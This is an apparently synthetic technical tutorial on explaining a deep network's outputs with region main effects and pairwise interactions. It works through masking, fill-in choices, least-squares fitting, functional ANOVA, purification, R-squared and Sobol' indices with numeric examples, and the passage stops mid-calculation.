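# Approximating a Deep Network's Predictions with Region Effects and Pairwise Interactions

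## What does it mean to explain a network by region effects and pairwise interactions?

A deep network computes its answer with millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from them. A common alternative is to fit a much simpler formula to the network's outputs. The formula has a constant, one effect for each region of the input (such as a patch of an image or a stretch of DNA) and, in its richer version, one interaction for each pair of regions. A person can read this formula term by term, and anyone who can run the network can measure the formula's error by giving both the same altered inputs and comparing the results.

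Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace the statistics behind this kind of explanation to Ronald Fisher's 1925 analysis of variance, which built on decades of crop data from an English agricultural station. In 1949 John Tukey identified non-additivity as the key property of an interaction. For example, water and fertiliser together may raise a yield by more than the sum of what each adds alone. Field trials were expensive, so statisticians often assumed that interactions among three or more factors were zero. Running a network costs less than a field trial, so we can test that assumption for a network.

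### One photograph, cut into regions

An image classifier is a network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Given a picture of an airliner on a runway, it computes a score for each label, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

We divide the photograph into regions and treat each as a single unit. The regions may be squares of a grid or irregular patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Our first example has two regions, the aircraft and the background. The logit for "airliner" is 7 on the whole picture and 4 with the background removed. (These numbers, and those in the examples below, are invented.) A mask is a choice of which regions to keep and which to remove, so two regions allow four masks and *n* regions allow 2ⁿ. For a fixed photograph,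 the network is therefore a function of *n* on/off switches, which is how *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) treats it.

### What takes the place of a removed region

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with other values, called the fill-in. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 explanation methods that work by removal. The methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they examine and how they summarise the changes. Most fill-ins in use are variants of three types.

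The simplest is a fixed value, such as grey. In the example, the aircraft on grey has a logit of 4, so the background is worth 7 − 4 = 3. Another choice is content from other inputs: paste in backgrounds from the rest of the dataset, whatever the kept region shows, and average the logits. If the dataset holds runways, clouds and kitchens in equal numbers, and the aircraft scores 7, 6 and 2 on them, the average is 5 and the background is worth 2. The last is content drawn to match the kept region. Aircraft do not occur in kitchens, so only runways and clouds remain, the average is 6.5, and the background is worth 0.5. The network and the photograph have not changed, only the meaning of "removed". In symbols, with $x_S$ for the kept content and $F$ for the network, the three quantities are

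$$F(x_S, b), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[F(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $b$ is the fixed value and $X_{\bar S}$ is the content put in place of the removed regions.

Covert and colleagues argue that only the matched fill-in is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It is also the hardest to produce, because estimating it is more complex and error-prone (*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, 2023). The other two need only the network and some data, which probably explains much of their popularity.

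*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows how much the choice of what replaces a removed region matters on real pictures. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results mean that the background matters more than the car. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the drop to the greyed picture being unlike the images the classifier was trained on. When they used a generative network to fill the same gaps with plausible content, the probability often fell less.

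They also cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole in several ways. A classifier that was right on 92.3% of the originals was still right on 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% with plausible background and 4.4% with random noise. Blurring hardly removes the bird, because, as *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out, the blurred image still depends on what was there. The low accuracy with noise doesn't show that noise removes the bird most completely, because the bird's outline remains visible and the noise itself may disrupt the classifier.

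### Main effects, interactions and the two models

Fix the fill-in at grey and write down the logit for all four masks: 1 with both regions removed, 4 with the aircraft alone, 2 with the background alone, 7 with both. Starting from the empty picture, the aircraft adds 3 and the background adds 1. These are main effects, the parts of the output that belong to one region alone. Together with the constant they account for 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The network gives 7, and the missing 2 is the pairwise interaction, the part of the joint effect of two regions that their main effects leave over:

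$$7 - 4 - 2 + 1 = 2.$$

A negative interaction would mean that the regions partly duplicate each other.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if region $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. The additive model is

$$g_1(z) = c + \sum_i a_i z_i,$$

and the pairwise model adds a term for every pair,

$$g_2(z) = c + \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, z_i z_j.$$

With two regions the pairwise model has four coefficients for four masks and is exact. The additive model has to compromise. Its least-squares fit, with the four masks weighted equally, is $0.5 + 4z_1 + 2z_2$:

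| Mask | Network's logit | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both removed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Aircraft only | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Background only | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both kept | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |

The aircraft's effect is now 4 rather than 3. It adds 3 when the background is removed and 5 when the background is present, and the fit takes the average. A main effect therefore also depends on how the masks are weighted in that average, and papers weight them differently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which switches a network's internal features on and off instead of image regions, weights all masks equally in its main analysis. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), which explains networks that score how well a picture matches a caption, has a setting that gives more weight to masks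 that remove little, on the grounds that the resulting inputs look more like ordinary ones.

Suppose a strip of sky had been grey all along, and count it as a third region. Restoring it does not change the logit when at most one of the other regions is present, but when all three are present the logit is 8.5. The constant, the main effects and the pairwise interactions still add up to 7. The remaining 1.5 is a higher-order interaction, the part of the joint effect of three or more regions that no smaller group accounts for, and the pairwise model has no term for it.

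A pairwise model therefore assumes that such leftovers are small. A picture with 50 superpixels has about 1.1 quadrillion masks. The additive model approximates the network's outputs on all of them with 51 coefficients, and the pairwise model uses 1,276. Adding terms for triples, quadruples and so on would eventually reproduce any function of the masks, but there would be too many terms for a person to read. Even 1,276 coefficients are a lot to read, so in practice one would look at the largest.

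Whether two regions interact depends on which output is measured. Suppose a classifier has two labels, the rival label's logit is fixed at 0, and each of two regions adds 2 to the correct label's logit, which starts at 0. The regions do not interact in logits, because their effects simply add. But the probability of the correct label is 0.50 with neither region, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28 only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

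Counting correct answers causes a cruder version of the same problem. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of how classifiers use backgrounds, has a category for pictures that a classifier labels correctly as a whole but incorrectly from the foreground alone and from the background alone. Foreground and background interact in whether the classifier is correct, but not necessarily in its logits. If each contributes 2 to the correct label's logit and the rival label's logit is 3, the classifier needs both to answer correctly, even though their effects on the logit are additive.

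### Three problems that share one formula

People use "an additive approximation of the network" for at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One approach is to explain a single image over its own masks, as in the example so far. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each result and fits an additive model to the probability of a label, giving more weight to masked images closer to the original. In one picture, the classifier's leading labels were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). A separate fit for each label picked out superpixels that made sense for it, and showed that the electric guitar prediction relied on the fretboard. The fretboard's coefficient applies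 only to that picture, since the superpixel with the same number in another photograph may be a patch of carpet.

Another is to explain many images at once, with one function of each region's content:

$$F(x) \approx c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $f_i$ takes the contents of region $i$, and the same $f_i$ must work for every input. The formula is a generalized additive model (GAM), which sums one learned function per input feature, extended with functions of two features. It suits tables of data better than photographs, because a column means the same thing in every row. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) fitted such a formula to a network that predicts bicycle rentals, and adding pairs cut the root mean squared error from 0.98 to 0.60. Pairs help because demand peaks at the morning and evening rush hours on working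 days but around midday at weekends, and no single curve for the time of day, shifted up or down, can have both shapes.

Some methods, such as FastSHAP, only resemble this kind of explanation. FastSHAP trains one model to produce region effects for any input, and *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) presents its objective alongside the one for a single input. In FastSHAP, the effect of region $i$ is a function of the entire input, so the effect of a runway can change with the aircraft in front of it. FastSHAP quickly produces a separate explanation for each image, in the form of Shapley values, which split every interaction equally among its members. This does not show that one function of each region alone would be enough.

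The remaining problem is to explain recombined inputs. An experimenter can choose a few contents for each region, build every combination (a factorial design), and test whether the responses are sums of part terms. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (Arun, 2022) describes shapes that join one of seven left halves to one of seven right halves, which gives 49 objects to predict from 14 part terms. The data come from neurons and human observers, but the same logic applies to networks. Averaging over all the wholes that contain a part gives that part's contribution, so the experimenter doesn't have to show the part alone, with an artificial cut edge. If the sum is systematically wrong, the whole has some property that its parts lack.

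Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did something similar to image classifiers to build a hard test set. He pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy with the same objects on plain grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, a building in the background lowered accuracy by 51.3 percentage points for airplanes and 2.1 for dogs. Clouds lowered it by 4.2 points for airplanes and did not lower it for dogs. Replacing clouds with a building therefore lowers accuracy by about 47 points for airplanes and 2 for dogs. In an additive model, these two losses would be equal. But accuracy only counts correct answers, so part of the gap may only mean that the classifiers recognise dogs by a larger margin. The logits could be closer to additive than the accuracies are.

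A good fit in one of these problems does not guarantee a good fit in another. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation that is faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere, but add that a globally faithful explanation would also be faithful locally. That is true only if "globally" includes masked and recombined pictures, and fitting a formula to natural photographs involves neither.

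Suppose that a network's logit for "coast" is 6 when the left and right halves of a picture both show sea, and 0 otherwise. In the available photographs, the halves are always both sea or both forest, so a formula that adds 3 for each half showing sea matches the network on all of them. But for a picture with sea on the left and forest on the right, the formula predicts 3 and the network gives 0. If we mask a sea picture in every combination (greying out neither half, the left, the right, or both), the best additive fit is off by 1.5 each time, because the whole effect is an interaction between the halves.

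Success with masks does not carry over to recombination either. An explanation of an airplane photographed against clouds compares the clouds with grey, so it has no term for a building put in their place. Going from recombined inputs back to natural ones is also difficult. Arun concedes that although it is easy to assemble pictures from a chosen set of parts, it is unclear whether every natural image can be divided into parts that recur in enough other images to fit the model. Combining parts can also create new features. Two contours that meet at an arbitrary point form a corner, which neither contour's term covers. Arun avoided this by making all his contours end at the same two points, but the contours in a photograph of an airport do not all end at the same two points.

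## How are the effects and interactions estimated?

Estimating the formula for one photograph takes four steps. We choose the regions, draw masks at random, run the network on the picture that each mask produces, and fit the formula to the recorded outputs. Each mask supplies one row of data. The row holds the network's logit $y$, the on/off switches $z_i$ and, for the pairwise model, the product $z_i z_j$ for each pair. Least squares then finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors over all the masks $m$:

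$$\min_{c,\,a,\,b}\ \sum_m \Big(y_m - c - \sum_i a_i z_{mi} - \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, z_{mi} z_{mj}\Big)^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works even on a network whose internals nobody can inspect.

In the simplest sampling scheme, we keep each region independently with the same probability $p$, called the mask density. At density 1/2 every mask is equally likely, but few leave a picture that resembles the original. With 50 regions, about 97% of masks keep between 18 and 32, so the regression mostly describes the network's predictions on pictures with about half their regions missing.

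For $d$ regions the pairwise model has

$$1 + d + \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

coefficients. A 4 × 4 grid of regions gives 137, which a few hundred masks can determine. A 16 × 16 grid has 256 regions and 32,640 pairs, for a total of 32,897 coefficients. With fewer masks than coefficients, least squares has no single answer, because many different sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

### Every function of masks has an exact expansion

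Write $F(S)$ for the network's output when we keep the set of regions $S$ and remove the rest. We can always write this output as a sum of terms, one for each group of regions inside $S$:

$$F(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T, \qquad w_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F(S).$$

The term for the empty group is the output with everything removed. The term for a pair is the four-mask sum from the airliner example. For a triple, we take the output with all three regions, subtract the outputs for the three pairs, add the outputs for the three single regions, and subtract the output with everything removed.

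The expansion has $2^d$ terms, as many as there are masks, so it matches the network on every mask. It would match random numbers assigned to the masks just as well, so an exact fit with all orders included is not evidence about the network. The additive and pairwise models leave terms out and can fail to fit, so a good fit from them is informative.

### The best additive fit to a three-region function

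Suppose that a picture has three regions and that the network's output is

$$f = 2a + b + c + 2ab + 4abc,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if we keep the region and 0 if we remove it. This is already the subset expansion. Regions $a$ and $b$ have an interaction of 2, the other two pairs have none, and all three together have a higher-order interaction of 4.

To find the best additive fit at density 1/2, we compare averages. Over the four masks that keep $a$, the outputs are 2, 5, 3 and 10, with a mean of 5. Over the four that remove it they are 0, 1, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1. The coefficient of $a$ is the difference, 4. The same calculation gives 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 for $b$ and 4 − 2 = 2 for $c$. (The shortcut works because the masks are balanced: whether we keep $a$ tells us nothing about whether we keep $b$ or $c$.) The mean output over all eight masks is 3, and a typical mask keeps half of each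 region's effect, so the constant is 3 − (4 + 3 + 2)/2 = −1.5. The fit is

$$-1.5 + 4a + 3b + 2c.$$

| Regions kept | $f$ | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| a | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| a, c | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| b, c | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

As with the aircraft, the fitted coefficient is an average. Adding $a$ raises the output by 2 in an empty picture, which is its coefficient in $f$, by 4 if only $b$ is there, by 2 if only $c$ is there and by 8 if both are. The mean of the four is 4. At a general density $p$ the average is $2 + 2p + 4p^2$, which is 2.24 at density 0.1 and 7.04 at density 0.9. Anyone who quotes a region's effect should therefore quote the density too. (Shapley values use yet another weighting of the same differences.)

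Adding pairs causes a further surprise. The best pairwise fit at density 1/2 is

$$0.5 + a + 4ab + 2ac + 2bc,$$

which misses $f$ by only 0.5 on every mask. But the separate terms for $b$ and $c$ have vanished, even though each region raises the output by 1 on its own, and two interactions have appeared that are not in $f$. The pairwise model has no term for the triple, so least squares spreads the triple's effect over the smaller terms.

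We can stop the main effects from shifting by measuring each switch from its average. With $u = a - \tfrac12$, $v = b - \tfrac12$ and $w = c - \tfrac12$, the same function is

$$f = 3 + 4u + 3v + 2w + 4uv + 2uw + 2vw + 4uvw.$$

Stopping this expansion after the main effects gives the best additive fit. Stopping after the pairs gives the best pairwise fit, with the same main effects. So a table of coefficients in 0/1 form and a table in centred form can give quite different impressions of which regions matter on their own, even when they describe the same fit.

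### Fitting many effects with few masks

Sparse regression can help when there are more coefficients than masks. It adds a penalty to the squared error, usually $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it works well when a few regions account for most of the output. It can also pick out a few large interactions from many candidates.

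In pathology, for example, a classifier may look for tumours in a scan with billions of pixels. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, divide a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and fit an additive model to the classifier's logit, with 256 patch effects and no pairwise terms. For ordinary images of 224 pixels a side, they use 1,023 masks, which is enough for the additive model but far too few to estimate 32,640 pairwise interactions. They choose $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation. For each of 30 values of $\lambda$, they fit the model to four fifths of the masks and measure the error on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been left out once.

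Removing a patch here means replacing it with its average colour, which preserves the coarse content of the picture. The additive model explained the classifiers' responses better with this fill-in than with grey. R-squared, measured on masks held out from the fit, was about 0.07 higher for each of two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. R-squared here is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the classifier's output. The better fit does not show that average colour is the better definition of "removed", because a weaker alteration may produce a simpler response.

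The regression can also describe the 256 effects with two sets of coefficients at once, one for individual patches and one for Haar wavelets, which are contrasts between neighbouring blocks of patches (the left half of a block against its right half, for instance). Describing a large object then takes a few wavelet coefficients instead of dozens of patch coefficients. With only 127 masks, the wavelets raised the held-out R-squared modestly, from 0.580 to 0.612 on ResNet-50 and from 0.602 to 0.627 on VGG16. But much of the ranking of patches depends on which 127 masks are drawn, which is a more serious problem for readers of these maps. Repeating the procedure with different random masks gave maps whose rank correlation averaged only 0.53 and 0.52 on the two networks.

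On larger pictures, 256 patches are too coarse to show a small tumour, so Danese and colleagues begin with a search. They split the picture into 16 squares, replace one square at a time and record the change in the logit. If a square's change is more than a quarter of the largest change, they cut it into four and repeat the process. The regression on 127 masks then ranks the areas that the search did not resolve. The whole procedure took a median of 176 classifier runs on tissue slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, and the resulting maps agreed well with pathologists' outlines of the tumours. This agreement does not measure how closely the additive model fits the classifier on slides, and the R-squared values above come from ordinary photographs.

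Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can make each piece of redundant evidence look unimportant. Suppose that either of two tumour spots is enough to raise the logit by 1, so that $f = a + b - ab$. Replacing one spot changes nothing because the other is still visible. Random masks often remove both, and the additive fit at density 1/2 gives each spot an effect of 0.5, so the regression can detect evidence that the search misses.

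### Testing pairs before fitting them

Another way to avoid 32,640 pairwise terms is to find the pairs that interact and include terms only for those. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced Archipelago, which tests every pair directly. For regions $i$ and $j$, it computes the familiar difference of four outputs twice, once with all the other regions kept and once with all of them removed. It then averages the squares of the two results.

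In the three-region function, the pair $a$, $c$ shows no interaction when $b$ is absent (3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0). When $b$ is present, the same calculation gives 10 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so the pair's score is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The pair $b$, $c$ also scores 8, and the pair $a$, $b$ scores 20. Testing in two contexts reveals interactions that depend on a third region. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ form one group. Tsang and colleagues score each group by adding it to a blank input, but we could instead give the detected pairs their own terms in a regression.

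Most of the required outputs are used for many pairs. For 256 regions, the whole test takes 65,794 runs of the network, which is twice the number of coefficients in the pairwise model and a lot for a single picture. With 50 superpixels, it takes a more reasonable 2,552 runs, and Tsang and colleagues use superpixels for images. The test saves work in the regression that follows, which may need only a few dozen pairwise terms.

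The method assumes that no important interaction requires some regions to be present and others to be removed. If a logit rose only when regions 1, 2 and 3 were present and regions 4, 5 and 6 were removed, every pair test would return zero in both contexts. Tsang and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because a blank has no meaning of its own. This seems reasonable for text, but a grey patch in a photograph can disturb a classifier, as the freight-car example showed.

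Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on four synthetic functions of 40 features. It ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair on all four. Two-way analysis of variance, the classical test for pairs, was also perfect on a function built from products of two features. It was close to guessing on the other three, which contain interactions among as many as 20 features. This is probably because a random mask at density 1/2 keeps all 20 given regions only about once in a million draws. The comparison favours Archipelago because Tsang and colleagues chose interactions that appear in its two contexts.

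### Features with more than two values

A region in a mask has two states, but a column of a table, such as age or temperature, has many. Its main effect is then a curve, and a pairwise interaction is a surface. Functional ANOVA defines these terms through averages. If the features are independent,

$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[F], \qquad f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0,$$

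and so on for larger groups. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own features, and no two terms are correlated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms.

The centred form of the three-region function is its functional ANOVA at density 1/2. For the whole picture, where $f = 10$, the two expansions divide the output very differently:

| Term | Subset expansion | Functional ANOVA |
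|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1.5 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 2 | 1 |
| a, c | 0 | 0.5 |
| b, c | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 0.5 |

The triple accounts for 4 of the 10 in the subset expansion, which starts from an empty picture, and 0.5 in functional ANOVA, which starts from the average masked picture.

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate the curves and surfaces for a trained network by sorting each feature's values into $L$ bins and fitting a table of main effects for each feature and a table of interactions for each pair, again by least squares. They then centre the tables so that every row and column of an interaction table sums to zero. With ten features and five bins each, the formula has 761 free coefficients, while the full grid has almost 10 million cells. With two bins per feature, the number of free coefficients is the same as for masks.

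Kim and colleagues report that ORACLE recovered known interactions more accurately than Shapley-based methods on synthetic functions and on tabular data with a small or moderate number of features. They do not claim the same for images and text, where they used a network's internal values as features and a grid of bins has no obvious meaning.

### Correlated features need a convention

The formulas above can give wrong results when features are correlated. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be −1 or 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let $F = X_1 + X_2$, which has no interaction. When $X_1$ is 1, $X_2$ averages 0.5, so the formula gives $X_1$ a main effect of 1.5. When both features are 1, the main effects add up to 3 but the output is 2, so the formula gives a false interaction of −1. This happens because each main effect includes part of the other feature's effect. *ORACLE* states these formulas for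 a general input distribution under "mild regularity conditions", but in general they give the orthogonal decomposition only when features are independent. A least-squares fit of the tables gives the correct answer in this example.

Least squares alone does not settle how to divide a function into terms, however. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that

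$$X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2 = (X_1+1)(X_2+1) - 1.$$

The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has only an interaction and a constant. Both make the same predictions, so we can't determine which is right from any amount of data.

Lengerich and colleagues adopt a rule that Giles Hooker proposed in 2007: an interaction may contain only what main effects cannot express. Their procedure, purification, takes a table of interactions, subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the corresponding main effect. It does the same with the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. For the airliner, whose interaction was 2 with both regions kept, one pass is enough:

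| Interaction table | Both removed | Aircraft only | Background only | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After moving the aircraft averages | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| After moving the background averages | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The aircraft's effect rises from 3 to 4 and the background's from 1 to 2. The new values are the coefficients of the additive fit. The predictions do not change.

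The averages depend on how often each combination occurs, and this is where correlation matters. For two bell-curved features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the product $X_1X_2$ tends to be large whenever $X_1$ is far from zero in either direction. Hooker's rule therefore gives each feature a main effect of

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x^2 - 1).$$

When the correlation is 0, this effect is zero and the product is a pure interaction. When the correlation is 0.5, the effect is $0.4(x^2-1)$. The function is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the data.

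Purification can considerably change how a real model is interpreted. In a model of Californian house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this effect. Lengerich and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees to imitate COMPAS, a score that guides bail decisions in the United States. Many of the trees' main effects had the opposite sign to those in models without interactions until purification made the signs agree. The strength of the purified effects still depended on the assumed data distribution.

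Hooker's rule gives a unique answer only if the features can vary separately. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, derive an explicit form of the decomposition for continuous features, provided the density is positive throughout a box of possible values. They also note that with dependent features, a term is uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller groups of its features. Two main effects may still be correlated, so the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the output.

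If two features are exact copies, we cannot tell from the data which of them the network uses. The software package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) uses the solution with the smallest squared terms, which gives each copy half of the effect. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) instead excludes from a feature's effect anything the other features could reproduce. It puts whatever the features share, along with all the interactions, into a single remainder.

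The same ambiguity can arise with masks. Danese and colleagues draw theirs in blobs, so neighbouring patches are usually kept or removed together. If $a$ and $b$ in the three-region function were always kept or removed together, the best additive fit would give them a joint effect of 7 and raise the coefficient of $c$ from 2 to 3. We could not tell from the outputs how to divide the 7 between $a$ and $b$, and a penalty on absolute values would not help, since it is the same for 7 + 0 as for 3.5 + 3.5. With masks we can avoid the problem by drawing each switch independently, but doing this with the columns of a table creates combinations that may never occur, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms.

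## What does R-squared measure, and on which test set?

R-squared is the usual score for how closely a formula of region effects matches a network. We run the network on a set of masks, compute the formula's prediction for each, and compare:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_m)^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_m$ is the network's output on mask $m$, $\hat y_m$ is the formula's prediction, and $\bar y$ is the mean of the network's outputs over the test masks. A score of 1 means the formula matches the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. For the airliner, the additive fit is off by 0.5 on each of the four logits, so its mean squared error is 0.25. The variance of the logits (1, 4, 2 and 7) is 5.25, which gives an R-squared of 1 − 0.25/5.25 = 0.95.

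R-squared cannot be negative on the masks we used for fitting, because least squares fits them at least as well as a constant alone, which gives an R-squared of 0. On new data, the formula's squared error can exceed the variance, making R-squared negative. Ignoring the regions and guessing the average would then have been more accurate.

This calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so a high R-squared does not mean the formula predicts accurately. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula had an R-squared of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network reached 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to those costs reached 0.78.

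The linear formula that imitates the network predicts the costs much worse than the other linear formula. If both are least-squares fits on the test data, the gap of 0.11 can only come from network errors that are linear in the inputs. The first formula reproduces those errors, as it should if the aim is to explain the network.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on the function $x \sin x$, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network learned it well (0.98), but the best straight line through its outputs scored about −0.01, because the curve is symmetric around zero. The function has only one input, so an interaction can't explain the low score. A low score for a linear formula is therefore evidence of interactions only when each input has two values, as the switches in a mask do.

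### The variance splits by interaction order

If we keep each region independently with probability $p$, we can work out the R-squared of the best additive and pairwise models from the network's function alone. We measure each switch from its average, as before, but now at any density:

$$F(z) = \sum_{T} I_T \prod_{i \in T} (z_i - p).$$

The coefficient $I_T$ is the joint effect of the group $T$ (or the plain effect, for a single region), averaged over random masks of the other regions. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives this expansion for games in which players form coalitions and each player can have a different probability of joining. Here, the regions are the players.

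The expansion is functional ANOVA applied to masks, so the variances of its terms add up. Each centred switch has variance $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} [p(1-p)]^{|T|}\, I_T^2 .$$

The best additive model consists of the constant and the single-region terms, so its R-squared is the share of the variance that comes from main effects. The pairwise model's R-squared also includes the share that comes from pairs. (*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* states the same result for a language model's internal features.)

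For the three-region function $f = 2a + b + c + 2ab + 4abc$ at density 1/2, the centred coefficients were 4, 3 and 2 for the regions, 4, 2 and 2 for the pairs, and 4 for the triple. Since $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, the variance splits as follows:

| Order | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | (4² + 3² + 2²)/4 | 7.25 | 0.806 |
| Pairs | (4² + 2² + 2²)/16 | 1.50 | 0.167 |
| Triple | 4²/64 | 0.25 | 0.028 |
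| Total | | 9.00 | 1 |

R-squared is 0.81 for the additive model and 0.97 for the pairwise model. The additive model's value also follows from its errors on the eight masks, since their mean square is 1.75 and 1 − 1.75/9 is 0.81.

R-squared measures the share of variance due to main effects only if the switches are independent. Danese and colleagues remove patches in blobs, which correlates the switches, as does the weighting that makes a regression return Shapley values. We can still compute R-squared in these cases, but it no longer measures that share.

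### Sobol' indices

Dividing the variance of each term by the total variance gives the Sobol' indices, which engineers and physicists have long used to find the inputs that matter most to a simulation. A region's first-order index is the share of the variance due to its main effect. In the example, the first-order indices are 0.44 for $a$, 0.25 for $b$ and 0.11 for $c$, which add up to the additive model's R-squared of 0.81.

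The total index of a region also includes every interaction in which the region takes part. It is 0.61 for $a$, 0.42 for $b$ and 0.19 for $c$. These add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every member. The total index also has a more direct definition, as the variance that remains, on average, when we fix all the other switches:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid z_j,\ j \neq i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}.$$

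Adding $a$ raises the output by 2, 4, 2 or 8, depending on which other regions are present. At density 1/2, a region that changes the output by $\Delta$ contributes a variance of $\Delta^2/4$, so the average over the four cases is (4 + 16 + 4 + 64)/16 = 5.5, and 5.5/9 is 0.61.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) estimates both indices for the regions of an image directly from the classifier's outputs, without fitting a regression. If the two are nearly equal, the region acts mostly on its own. A large gap means that its effect depends on other regions. In one of the paper's images, the "lynx tips" (presumably the ear tufts) mattered only when an eye was visible. A map of first-order indices would understate the importance of such a region. If a region's total index is near zero, we can ignore it,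 at least for the masks in use.

The masks of Fel and colleagues can also fade a region partway towards the fill-in. A main effect is then a curve, and the first-order indices add up to the R-squared of the best sum of curves. That R-squared is at least as high as that of a formula linear in the amount of fading.

### One function, many values of R-squared

All the values for the three-region function so far are for density 1/2. At density 0.9 the average effects are larger, because each region usually has the others to interact with. They are 7.04 for $a$ (from $2 + 2p + 4p^2$), 6.04 for $b$ and 4.24 for $c$. The average pairwise interactions are 5.6 for $a$ and $b$ and 3.6 for each of the other two pairs, and the triple's is still 4. With $p(1-p) = 0.09$, the variances are

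$$\begin{aligned}
\text{main effects:}\quad & 0.09 \times (7.04^2 + 6.04^2 + 4.24^2) = 9.362\\
\text{pairs:}\quad & 0.09^2 \times (5.6^2 + 3.6^2 + 3.6^2) = 0.464\\
\text{triple:}\quad & 0.09^3 \times 4^2 = 0.012
\end{aligned}$$

with a total of 9.838. If we refit both models at this density, R-squared is 0.95 for the additive model and 0.999 for the pairwise model. The interactions in $f$ are the same as before, but they now account for much less of the variance.

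Next we take the additive model from density 1/2, $-1.5 + 4a + 3b + 2c$, and test it at density 0.9 without refitting. Its error on each mask is the same as before, but the masks now have different weights. The whole picture, where the model is off by 2.5, makes up 0.729 of the masks. Each mask that removes one region has a weight of 0.081, each that removes two has 0.009, and the empty picture has 0.001. The mean squared error is

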